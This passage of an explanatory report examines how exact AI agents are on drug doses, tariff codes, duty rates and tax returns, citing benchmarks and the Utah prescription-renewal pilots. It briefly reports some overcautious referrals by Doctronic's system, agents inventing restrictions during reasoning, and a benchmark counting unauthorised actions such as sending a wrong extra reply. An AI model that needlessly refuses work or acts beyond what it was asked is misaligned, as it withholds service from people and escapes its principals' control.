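2. Concentration: 1,250 mg ÷ 5 ml = 250 mg/ml
3. Volume: 100 mg ÷ 250 mg/ml = 0.4 ml

The table shows what happens if one input is wrong and the rest of the arithmetic is right.

| Error | Volume | Size of the dose |
|---|---|---|
| The scales read 10.2 kg | 0.408 ml | 2% too high |
| Someone enters the weight in pounds (22) as kilograms | 0.88 ml | 2.2 times too high |
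| Someone uses the bottle's 50 ml instead of the 5 ml | 4 ml | 10 times too high |
| Someone reads 1.25 g as 1.25 mg | 400 ml | 1,000 times too high |

The 2% error is harmless because it is well within the 10% that the Canadian intensive-care specialists allowed for most drugs, and a nurse could hardly measure 0.408 ml. The thousandfold error would be easy to catch, because 400 ml is eight full bottles.

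The two errors in between are more dangerous because the volumes look reasonable. The correct answer to another question in the same test, about ibuprofen syrup, is 15 ml, so a nurse can't tell from the volume alone that 4 ml is too much. The tenfold error comes from a number that the question includes but the calculation doesn't need. Dose tests for agents should include such numbers, because real labels and records are full of them.

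### Nine questions for nurses and models

Levin and colleagues gave nine questions of this kind to 101 nurses from children's and neonatal departments, and to three models. The nurses averaged 93.14%. ChatGPT-4o and Claude got all nine right, and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, got six. All of Llama's wrong doses were too low.

The tests took place between June and August 2024, so the models are old. OpenAI had released GPT-4o that May. The paper calls the Claude model 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others, but it also gives the version's age as two months, which fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

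Nine questions are too few to show that the two best models were more accurate than the nurses. A model with the nurses' average accuracy would get all nine right about 53% of the time (0.9314⁹) if the questions were equally hard. The result shows that good models could already do this arithmetic in 2024. But the questions supplied the child's weight or the amount of drug ordered, and the concentration in the bottle, so answering them didn't require knowing whether 10 mg per kilogram was a sensible dose of dipyrone.

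### Finding the error in a prescription

GPT-4o did much worse when the task required that kind of knowledge. Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, wrote 60 cases about children and asked four systems whether each contained a medication error. Thirty cases had no error, 12 had a wrong dose, 8 had a wrong frequency and 10 had a wrong drug. Each system reviewed every case in English and in Arabic in August 2025.

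| System | Released | Correct in English | Correct in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | February 2023; moved to GPT-5 in August 2025 | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The paper also gives a wider range, 53.3% to 93.3%, for cases split by medical specialty and language. GPT-5 has both the lowest and highest scores, with 8 of 15 respiratory cases right in Arabic and 14 of 15 neurology cases right in English. Each group has so few cases that a single answer changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

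To review a prescription, GPT-4o had to know which drug and dose suited the child's illness, and it could also lose marks by objecting to a correct prescription. Its fall from 100% to 76.7% therefore doesn't mean that it had become worse at arithmetic. In English it missed 8 of the 30 errors and raised 6 false alarms. The scores combine wrong doses with wrong drugs and frequencies, so they don't measure how well any system judges doses alone.

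Copilot caught 29 of the 30 errors in English, which would be useful to a pharmacist who wants a second look at prescriptions, but it also flagged 7 of the 30 correct ones. If 2% of a hospital's prescriptions contained an error, 1,000 prescriptions would produce about 248 warnings at these rates, and about 19 of them would be real. The test cases were also tidy, with complete information and never more than one error each.

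### The right sum for the wrong kidneys

A dose can be arithmetically correct and still be wrong for the patient. The kidneys remove many drugs from the blood, so when the kidneys fail, a normal dose can build up to a harmful level. Dialysis removes some of the drug, at a rate that depends on the machine's settings.

Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked six freely available systems for antibiotic doses for three invented patients:

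- a 25-year-old woman weighing 60 kg, whose kidneys had suddenly failed and who had passed no urine for 24 hours
- an 11-year-old boy weighing 35 kg, who was on continuous dialysis and passed no urine
- a 2-year-old girl weighing 10 kg, who was on unusually fast dialysis but still passed urine

The first two cases needed cefepime and the third needed meropenem. Before asking the systems, the researchers used the medical literature to agree on a reference answer for each case. A system got full credit if its dose, interval and infusion time all matched, and partial credit if only the daily total did. Six researchers asked every system the questions between July and September 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5 and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

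OpenEvidence, a system built for doctors and trained on medical literature, agreed with the reference answers 94.3% of the time. Copilot, Claude and Perplexity each scored 69.3%, ChatGPT 50% and Gemini 27.9%.

Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who passed no urine. Hambrick and colleagues cite these answers as potentially toxic, and too much cefepime can harm the nervous system. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error, because 2,000 mg three times a day is 6,000 mg.

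One of Claude's answers for the two-year-old contained both a wrong dose and a tenfold conversion error. It recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, when the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg for a child of her weight. It then converted that range to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour instead of 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who followed the daily total would give the child at most half the recommended minimum, while one who set the pump by the hourly rate would give her 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, at least two and a half times the recommended maximum.

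Each researcher also gave one system the same prompts three times, in a new browser session each time, to see whether it would repeat its own answer. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest. This variation ranged from zero to 1,000%, where the highest dose was 11 times the lowest. It averaged 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT. Only one person repeated the prompts for each system, so these averages are based on very few answers.

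Hambrick and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on these systems alone to dose such patients, but that the systems can be useful for finding relevant research. They acknowledge that experts also disagree about some of these doses and that paid versions might do better. Nearly all the answers (98%) recommended measuring the drug in the patient's blood, which can reveal a dosing error after the first dose or two.

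According to the paper's discussion, the variation also arises because language models sample each token, and because they match patterns in text instead of applying the equations that describe how the body clears a drug.

The three cases don't test that explanation. Sampling makes variation possible, but a model that assigns the correct dose a probability of 99% will nearly always repeat it. The results also fit poorly with the claim about equations. ChatGPT used appropriate equations in 15 of its 18 answers but agreed with the literature only half the time, while OpenEvidence never used them and agreed most often. The equations may have had little influence on the doses, since Claude worked through several for the two-year-old and then gave a dose without deriving it. In these cases, finding the right published dose seems to have mattered more than calculating one.

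### What a 5% tolerance lets through

Scores on larger tests depend on the tolerance that the researchers chose. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has 1,047 questions based on patient notes and covers 55 calculators that doctors use, such as formulas for kidney function. Laboratory values, physical measurements and converted doses count as correct if they are within 5% of the reference answer. Dates and risk scores must match exactly. GPT-4, the best model tested, got 50.9% right. Only 40 of the questions concern doses, and those involve converting between drugs, so the overall score is weak evidence of whether a model can dose a patient.

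A small error in an intermediate value can cause a large error in a drug dose. Suppose a hospital halves the dose of a drug when a patient's kidneys clear less than 30 ml of blood a minute. If the true figure is 29.5 and the agent calculates 30.5, its answer is only 3.4% too high and passes a test that allows 5% error, but the patient gets twice the intended dose.

A loose tolerance can also let a wrong method pass. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests models on the calculations that medical physicists do, mostly for radiation, with tolerances of 0.5% to 2% depending on the task. In one example, leaving out the correction for distance from the radiation source makes the machine's setting 3% too high. That error fails the task's 1% tolerance but would pass at 5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model, left the correction out of 19 of 20 such calculations. Testers who know which mistakes matter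 should therefore set the tolerance below the smallest error those mistakes cause.

Marking each step can also catch a wrong method. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed faulty questions from MedCalc-Bench and had a language model check four things in each answer: the formula, the values taken from the patient's note, the arithmetic and the final result. An answer counted as correct only if all four were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of its answers had evidently been right by luck or close enough to pass, like the invented agent's 198 mg.

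Step marking may not explain the whole drop, because Wang and colleagues tightened the tolerance at the same time. Under their rule, a result of 10.65 must be accurate to within 0.005, about a hundred times stricter than 5%. The marking itself looks reasonable. On a sample of 46 questions, the marking model agreed with medical experts 78% to 98% of the time, depending on the step, and the experts agreed with each other 85% to 96% of the time.

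Some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong too. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator programs. One program, which converts opioid doses to equivalent doses of morphine, multiplied the strength of fentanyl patches by 0.13 instead of 2.4. Its answer for a patient using a patch would be about 18 times too low, and a model that converted the dose correctly would be marked wrong. Nusrat reports that a separate audit with physician oversight flagged 27.3% of the benchmark's reference answers as likely errors.

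### Stronger models with formulas and calculators

Doctors don't memorise most of these formulas, and an agent doesn't have to either. When Krohn-Grimberghe put the formula in the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The stronger GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong with the best version of the prompt. GPT-5.2 didn't take the whole test, but its accuracy would be an estimated 94.7% to 97.4% if it could also solve everything that GLM-4.6V had solved. The range depends on how many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark.

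In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each calculator, while a small Qwen model read the patient's note and filled in the inputs. This combination got 86.73% of the answers right, compared with 69.46% when the Qwen model did the whole task itself after similar training. Zhong and colleagues also cite a score of 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it could write and run its own code.

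Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from misreading the patient's note. In one, the model failed to infer that a patient taking a cholesterol drug had high cholesterol. The other 66 came from the programs or from the format of their answers.

One program had to convert 162.935 mg of the steroid hydrocortisone to an equivalent dose of dexamethasone. It identified drugs by searching for their names, and it searched for "cortisone" first. Because "hydrocortisone" contains that word, the program treated the drug as cortisone, a weaker steroid, and returned 4.89 mg, 19% below the benchmark's answer of 6.029 mg. The program would repeat this mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone, whereas a model that makes an arithmetic error for one patient may get the next one right. GPT-5.5 had checked each program against only eight examples.

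The benchmark's answer is also slightly off. By the usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone corresponds to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, which gives an answer of 6.11 mg. The benchmark apparently rounded the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037 partway through. The difference is 1.3%, so a model that answered 6.11 would pass with a 5% tolerance but fail with the tolerance Wang and colleagues used.

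The best four of the 12 models in Nusrat's tests scored between 99.3% and 100% on the calculations, with nine answers marked wrong between them. Four of those nine followed the official guidance on points that the questions had misstated or left open. The other five contained real errors, including three decimal slips that made a radiation dose wrong by a factor of ten. Even a very accurate model can therefore make a large error, of the kind that dose limits in ordering systems and pumps can catch.

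Even a recent model can calculate doses correctly and still miss errors when checking them. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the distance correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but when Nusrat showed it 20 results from a colleague who had left the correction out, it accepted 6 of them.

### Agents that renew prescriptions

Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions written by a doctor. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The system can then send renewals to the pharmacy by itself, though Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) adds that doctors review the next 1,000 after they are sent.

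The early results were mostly favourable. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system passed the remaining 28% to a doctor, and the doctors thought about a third of these referrals were overcautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has started an independent review.

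Later figures suggest that the system still handles only a minority of requests by itself. The blog Nonalgorithmic cites a report by the Utah radio station KUER that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients.

These results don't measure how well an agent calculates doses. Doctronic's system may not change a patient's treatment, so it only has to copy the existing dose, which current models do very reliably. August AI, a second renewal service that Utah approved in October, also may not change doses under its agreement with the state, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

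Another company, Nolla Health, has permission to go further and choose a new treatment, but only from eight acne medicines that patients put on their skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

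The main risk with renewals is that the old dose no longer suits the patient. Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised this in April when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that a renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient and adjust the dose. If a patient's kidneys have got worse since the last prescription, an agent that copies the old dose exactly may renew one that is now too high. The agent needs a recent kidney test to catch this, and a rule for when to pass the case to a doctor.

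## Tariff codes and duty rates

An agent can choose the right tariff code and multiply correctly but still declare the wrong duty, because it used an out-of-date rate or missed a second duty that applies.

### From a T-shirt to a duty

The first six digits of a tariff code are international. They come from the Harmonized System, which more than 200 customs administrations use, according to *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026). Countries can add digits of their own, and the United States adds four. The American code for a man's cotton T-shirt is 6109.10.00.12:

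| Part of the code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 61 | Knitted or crocheted clothing |
| 6109 | T-shirts, tank tops and similar garments |
| 6109.10 | Those made of cotton |
| 6109.10.00 | The same garments; the duty rate belongs to this level |
| 6109.10.00.12 | Men's |

The last two digits of the ten-digit code are for statistics. Tandom's lookup page *6109.10.00—Of cotton* shows the same 16.5% rate for all 14 ten-digit codes under 6109.10.00. Canada's ten-digit codes work the same way, with rates set at eight digits, according to a Government of Canada memorandum (2026).

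A man's polyester T-shirt has the code 6109.90.10.07 in Treayo's copy of the US schedule. The first four digits are the same as for cotton, but the rate is 32%. The heavier fibre determines the classification of a blend, so a shirt that is 55% cotton and 45% polyester counts as cotton. An agent therefore can't classify a shirt listed only as a "cotton blend".

The duty also depends on where the shirt comes from. Since July 24, 2026, the US has charged an additional 10% or 12.5% on most goods from 60 economies, under the rules in CBP's *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* (2026). The rate for India is 10%, according to PMMI's *USTR imposes Section 301 forced labor tariffs* (2026).

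Suppose an importer brings in $10,000 worth of men's T-shirts from India in early December 2026, and no exemption applies. Leaving out processing fees, the duty is:

Cotton: $10,000 × (16.5% + 10%) = $2,650

Polyester: $10,000 × (32% + 10%) = $4,200

Choosing the wrong fibre changes these amounts by $1,550, whereas rounding the declared value to the nearest dollar, as customs requires, changes them by less than a dollar.

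### How often agents find the right code

In *HSCODECOMP*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models and agents on 632 products from a large online shopping platform. The listings were messy, with long titles, marketing phrases and inconsistent details. A panel of 26 tariff experts supplied the correct codes. For each product, two of them chose a code independently, and a senior expert settled any disagreement.

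The best agent found the right ten-digit code for 46.8% of the products, compared with 95.0% for human experts. It ran on GPT-5 in the open-source framework SmolAgents, and it could search the web, look up the tariff rules and see the product's photo.

The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The team dropped products on which the experts couldn't agree, which removed some of the cases hardest for people. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* also reports an audit suggesting that some of the benchmark's codes are wrong. But neither is likely to explain most of the 48-point difference.

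The scores at each level show where the agent went wrong. The last column, calculated from the column before it, is the share of codes right at the previous level that were still right at this one.

| Digits | GPT-5 alone | Best agent | Stayed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| 6 | 60.0% | 62.4% | 86.6% |
| 8 | 41.5% | 52.4% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 29.3% | 46.8% | 89.4% |

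The agent was 86% accurate at each level, but it had to get five levels right in a row, which gives an overall accuracy of 47% (0.86⁵). Small error rates per digit compound in the same way when a model copies a long string.

More than half of the agent's wrong codes were already wrong within the first four digits, so most weren't near misses. The tools didn't change accuracy at two digits but raised it by 17.5 points at ten, probably because an agent can look up how the US divides a category but first has to decide what the product is.

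### Why more reasoning didn't help

Lan and colleagues tried several ways of getting agents to reason more. One was to run SmolAgents up to 16 times on each product and take the most common answer, which made almost no difference. Voting removes random errors, but an agent that misunderstands a rule will usually make the same mistake each time. For example, some models classified silicone products as rubber (chapter 40), although customs treats silicone as a plastic (chapter 39).

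In runs without photos, asking the agent to review its own work lowered its accuracy from 42.72% to 42.57%, a difference of one product. In some cases, an agent had the right code at first and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

Another agent, WebSailor, is designed to reason at length before it acts. It got 35.4% of the codes right when it did so, 37.3% with moderate reasoning and 40.8% when it went straight to its tools. Lan and colleagues call the problem "reasoning drift", meaning that the agent invents restrictions or misreads vague product details when it doesn't have the text of the rules to correct it.

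The text of the tariff rules mattered much more. Removing it lowered the best agent's accuracy from 46.8% to 36.7%. Adding the experts' own guidelines for resolving conflicts between headings also lowered accuracy, from 46.8% to 43.8%, so extra instructions don't always help either. These experiments used GPT-5, and newer models may make better use of both reasoning and guidelines.

### Right to six digits, wrong at ten

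Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained a Llama model on 18,254 customs rulings, letters in which CBP decides the code for an importer's product. They tested it on 200 other rulings. Their model, also called ATLAS, got the first six digits right for 57.5% of the products and all ten right for 40%. GPT-5 with reasoning got 55.5% and 25%.

The two models differ by four products at six digits, which could easily be chance, but by 30 at ten digits. The extra training therefore seems to have taught ATLAS mainly how the US subdivides the international categories.

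ATLAS got the first six digits right but the full code wrong for 35 of the 200 products. Whether that is close enough depends on which of the remaining digits are wrong. The ordinary duty is still right if only the last two are wrong. An earlier version of the HSCodeComp paper, by Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that recalled the code 6109.90.1050 for a man's polyester T-shirt. The last two digits should have been 07. The rate is 32% either way, but the customs entry would still contain a wrong code.

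The first eight digits of a tariff code set the duty rate, so an error in the seventh or eighth can change the duty. Code 6109.90 covers T-shirts of every material except cotton, and the next two digits separate polyester from wool and silk, which have their own rates. Yuvraj and Devarakonda didn't report accuracy at eight digits, but Lan and colleagues did. Of the codes that their best agent got right to six digits but not to ten, about 64% were already wrong at eight.

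An importer therefore can't estimate the duty from the number of correct digits, which averaged 6.3 out of ten for ATLAS. The lookup service TariffsAPI avoids a false answer in *T-shirts, singlets, tank tops and similar garments, knitted or crocheted* (2026), which gives no total duty for the four digits 6109 because the total depends on the full code.

The same arithmetic makes vendors' accuracy claims hard to interpret. A company selling GPT-5 as a classifier could truthfully advertise 82% accuracy at two digits or 29% at ten. Yuvraj and Devarakonda work for Flexify.AI, which has its own tariff product, so these figures also come from a vendor. Their test may be easier than real work. Another model wrote the product descriptions after reading the full rulings, including the correct codes, so the descriptions may mention deciding features that a seller's listing might leave out.

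### Asking for a missing fact

If a listing doesn't give a T-shirt's fibre content, an agent can't work it out by reasoning, but it can ask the seller. *Knowing When to Ask*, a 2026 paper from Amazon Web Services by Gao, Kang and colleagues, tested an agent that decides when to ask. The agent starts at the top of the tariff schedule and works down. At each level, it scores its possible next moves, including asking a question, from 0 to 100. If asking scores at least 10, the agent asks, reads the answer and scores the moves again.

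The test used 1,181 products from CBP rulings. A second model played a well-informed seller and answered the agent's questions from the ruling, with the tariff codes removed. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, accuracy on the full ten-digit code rose from 50.8% to 67.0%. Just telling the agent to ask when it was unsure raised accuracy to 52.0%.

The gain depended entirely on the answers. When the second model had only the product description, which the agent had already seen, accuracy was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.2% for an agent without the scoring method. For a cough drop containing menthol, the agent asked whether the product was packaged for sale as a medicine. The model with the ruling answered no, which led to the right code under confectionery, but the model with only the description answered yes, and the agent classified the cough drop as a pharmaceutical. A builder who connects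 such an agent to another model, instead of to someone who knows the product, may get confident answers that make the result worse.

Even 67% is probably higher than the agent would score in real use, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the answers the agent received contained customs judgements that a seller might not know. For an artificial flower made of plastic-coated fabric, the agent asked which material gave the flower its "essential character", a legal test for goods made of several materials. The ruling had already settled that question. A seller could report how much plastic the flower contains but might well get the legal test wrong.

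Answering questions also takes people's time. The agent asked 2.4 questions per product, up from 0.4, or about 12 extra questions for each additional correct code. When Gao and colleagues lowered the threshold for asking from 10 to 1, accuracy reached 72.5%, but the agent asked 5.9 questions per product. Each further correct code took about 64 more questions. That many questions might be reasonable for a shipment with $1,550 at stake, but not for a single T-shirt.

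With the same method, Opus 4.6 reached 62.1% on the ATLAS test and 69.3% on HSCodeComp. These scores are much higher than the earlier 40% and 46.8%, but the earlier systems had nobody well informed to ask, and Opus 4.6 is newer than GPT-5. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the scores also don't show how well today's best agents would do without help.

### The right code at the wrong rate

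These tests all stop at the code, but an importer also needs the right rate and any additional duties. For the $10,000 of cotton T-shirts from India, three separate errors would have these effects:

| Error | Duty declared | Difference from $2,650 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code (polyester) | $4,200 | $1,550 too much |
| Right code, outdated ordinary rate (21%) | $3,100 | $450 too much |
| Right code and ordinary rate, additional duty missed | $1,650 | $1,000 too little |

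An agent that searches old rulings for a tariff code could find the right code but copy an outdated duty rate with it. TariffLens' *The tariff classification of a man's T-shirt* reproduces a 1991 ruling that lists the code as 6109.10.0012 and the duty as 21%. A later CBP ruling lists the same code with a duty of 16.5% and includes a warning that rates can change. The US tariff schedule also changes often. By July 1, 2026, it had reached its eleventh revision of the year, according to USITC's *2026 HTS Revision 11* (2026).

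Additional duties have changed even faster. The Supreme Court struck down one set of tariffs in February 2026. A temporary 10% surcharge began that month and ended in July, when the present duties of 10% or 12.5% replaced it. Tandom's page for cotton T-shirts showed no additional duties in May, although the surcharge was in force. An agent that treated the page as complete would have underestimated the duty by 10% of the shipment's value.

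An additional duty also has its own code, which filers list on the entry next to the product's code. For goods from India, the additional rate was 10% both before and after July 24, but the code changed. An agent that used the old code after that date would have calculated the right total but filed an incorrect entry. CBP's 2025 message on *Additional Duties on Imports from China and Hong Kong* requires filers to report each duty under its own code, not combine the duties on one line.

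The agent can't always add the rates together. Livingston International's *USTR Section 301 forced labor duties take effect July 24, 2026* (2026) explains that the July measure sets a combined rate instead of an extra percentage for goods from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. The new duty can apply to goods from China on top of older duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR imposes new Section 301 forced labor tariffs* (2026).

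An agent can also apply a duty before it takes effect. On November 25, the US Trade Representative proposed a 25% tariff on goods from India. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares the proposal with the tariffs that the court struck down, and Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) notes that it has no effective date yet. An agent that used 25% instead of 10% in early December would overstate the duty on the T-shirts by $1,500. If the proposal takes effect, the existing 10% will count towards the 25%, so adding the two would also be wrong.

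To catch an outdated rate or a missing duty, the agent needs the product's country of origin, the date of entry and the tariff schedule in force on that date, because checking the product code again won't reveal either error.

### What the law expects of an importer who used software

The Tariff Act of 1930 requires the importer of record, the party legally responsible for the customs entry, to use "reasonable care" when classifying and valuing goods. It makes no exception for importers who relied on software, such as an AI agent.

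The penalty for a negligent misstatement that leads to unpaid duty can be up to twice the unpaid amount, or up to four times for gross negligence. Neither penalty can exceed the domestic value of the goods, which is also the maximum for fraud. An importer who negligently declared the $10,000 of polyester T-shirts as cotton would owe the missing $1,550 and could face a penalty of up to $3,100.

The Act excuses clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. Under the Act, an electronic system's unintentional repetition of one clerical error isn't such a pattern by itself. This provision might protect an importer whose software kept repeating a mistyped digit. It fits less well if an agent keeps choosing the wrong heading, because that is a mistake in applying the tariff rules rather than a typing error.

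In a negligence case, once the government has shown that the entry was false, the importer must prove that it took reasonable care. An importer that uses an agent should therefore keep a record of the product facts it relied on, the version of the schedule, the reasons for the code and the name of whoever reviewed it. A vendor's accuracy figure would be weak evidence of care, especially if it came from a test of six-digit codes.

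The importer can also ask CBP for a binding ruling before the goods arrive, which makes sense for a product it will import many times. If it discovers a negligent error later, it can limit the penalty to interest by disclosing the error and paying the missing duty before it learns of a formal investigation.

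## Measuring whether an agent is exact where it must be

A vendor's accuracy figure depends on what its test counted as correct. Builders can instead test an agent against their own specification, using the tolerance set for each field. The test needs varied cases and repeated runs to show how often the agent fails, and it should weight errors by the harm they cause.

### A scoring rule for each field

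*Exact-match scoring* marks an answer right only if it equals the reference answer, while *tolerance-aware scoring* accepts any answer within a stated distance of it. Phone numbers and tariff codes need exact match, though the scorer can ignore a missing hyphen if the dialling software does too. A banded dose also needs exact match, because the pharmacist stocks 198 mg and not 197 mg. The 6% limit applies when someone draws up the banding table.

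*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents prepare survey data, using a different accuracy rule for each type of variable. For a categorical variable, such as ethnicity, 95% of the entries had to match the researchers' own version. For a measurement, such as body mass index, the error had to be below about 0.01% of the scale, which allows only for computer rounding. The 95% rule makes sense for survey categories because researchers can reasonably code them in slightly different ways. If the same rule were applied to a list of patients' phone numbers, an agent could get one in twenty wrong and still pass.

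### Small imprecision and wrong units

An agent's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 3,392 problems about running mobile phone networks. A numeric answer within 1% of the reference earned full credit, one up to 5% off earned 90%, one up to 10% off earned 70%, and anything further off earned nothing. The study also calculated an exact-match score, which required an answer within 0.1% of the reference.

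| System | Tolerance-aware | Exact match | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without tools | 68.00% | 51.82% | 16.18 |
| Pipeline with tools | 84.64% | 79.05% | 5.59 |

GPT-4o lost more because many of its answers were close but not exact, while the pipeline calculated and checked its values with software. The gap between the two systems is weaker evidence for tools than it looks, because the same team built the pipeline and the benchmark, and the pipeline could look up signal quality, which GPT-4o had to guess. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model.

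The scoring rule can change which system looks better. ADAS, a method that designs agents automatically, tied with GPT-4o at 52.07% under exact match but was almost six points behind under tolerance-aware scoring.

Tong and colleagues separate small imprecision from errors of unit or magnitude because exact-match scoring gives both a zero. A data rate that is 0.5% off makes no practical difference to a network. But 30 dBm is 1 watt and 30 dBW is 1,000 watts, so one wrong letter in a power level can cut off coverage. Their scorer checks the unit and the order of magnitude first, and gives no credit if either is wrong. Such confusions made up 23% of GPT-4o's errors. A builder should report their count separately, because an average score doesn't show them.

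Two details of this scorer would cause problems in other evaluations. It counts an answer as an error of magnitude if its power of ten differs from the reference's by one or more. Taken literally, that rule fails an answer of 9.99 when the reference is 10.01, so it is safer to check the ratio between the two numbers. Partial credit is also misleading when the specification sets a firm limit. An agent that was 8% off on every answer would score 70%, even if the limit were 6% and every answer broke it. Grading each answer as pass or fail at the limit, and recording the size of each miss separately, avoids this.

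### Tax returns within five dollars

In an income tax calculation, a small error can indicate the wrong method. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information needed to calculate 51 fairly simple US tax returns. Its strict score counts a return as correct only if every checked line is exactly right, while its lenient score allows an error of up to $5 per line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.35% of returns right under the strict score and 51.96% under the lenient one.

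Much of that gap came from one mistake. For a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates directly:

$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789

The Internal Revenue Service requires people with taxable incomes below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table instead of calculating it. The table lists the same tax, $2,792, for every income from $26,000 up to $26,050, based on the middle of that range. The model was $3 off because it ignored the instruction to use the table, but the lenient score, which allows small errors, still counted its answer as correct. Bock and colleagues regard the strict score, which requires the exact amount, as the only one that matters for filing. The lenient score is still useful to a builder, because a large gap between the two scores suggests that one repeated small error may be spoiling many returns.

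Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report the newest results, for the 2025 tax year, in *Law And Order*. They also had models turn the tax forms into a program and then repair it using a separate set of worked returns. The program rows show the better of two repair methods.

| Model and method | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, answering directly | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-6, with web search | 66% | 78% |
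| GPT-6, writing and repairing a program | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, answering directly | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with web search | 64% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing and repairing a program | 95% | 95% |

With programs, the gap between strict and lenient scores disappears for both models. The two sets of scores aren't fully comparable, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs.

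### Building the cases

A test can miss a whole class of errors if none of its cases requires the relevant rule. Columbia University's DAPLab measured which rules were used in a set of 55 tax returns. An accountant designed ten cases, and a language model generated more taxpayers to cover other rules. A program then calculated each return and listed the rules it had applied, and the accountant reviewed all 55. The cases cover all 63 tax issues on the lab's list.

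The cases should also contain plausible wrong values. In one task type from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a user asks the agent to reply to the latest request for a packet. The mailbox also holds an older request and a newer, similar email from somebody else. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes separately from success because an agent can send both the right reply and a wrong one.

For the delivery company, the equivalent would be two patients with the same surname and similar phone numbers. Some cases should have no correct value to find, so that the right response is to stop and ask.

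### From fields to whole records

The formula for copying a string, pⁿ, also estimates the share of records that are fully correct, where p is the accuracy per field and n is the number of fields. At 99% accuracy per field, only 81.8% of 20-field records are fully correct. The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. In the survey test, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9% of the variables right. With about five variables per task, the formula predicts that it would complete 46% of the tasks. It completed 75%, partly because its errors were concentrated in a few tasks and partly because the tasks varied in size.

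On tax returns, one early mistake can make many later lines wrong. When GPT-6 answered directly, it got 83.2% of the cells right but only 38% of whole returns, which is the figure that people filing returns need.

### Repeating each run

Researchers use *pass^k* for the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same task. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

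pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that is right 90% of the time gets all of five runs right 59% of the time. A similar-looking measure, *pass@k*, is the probability of at least one success in k runs, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability of success in one run. For the same agent over five runs, it is 99.999%. That figure is relevant when somebody can pick the best of five drafts, but not when the agent's mistakes can't be undone, such as phoning a stranger.

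Because tasks differ in difficulty, the tester should estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a GPT-4o agent handled simulated airline customers in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. It succeeded in 42.4% of single runs and completed 20.0% of the tasks in all five runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 1.4% of them in all five. The agent evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a builder can avoid assigning it the second group.

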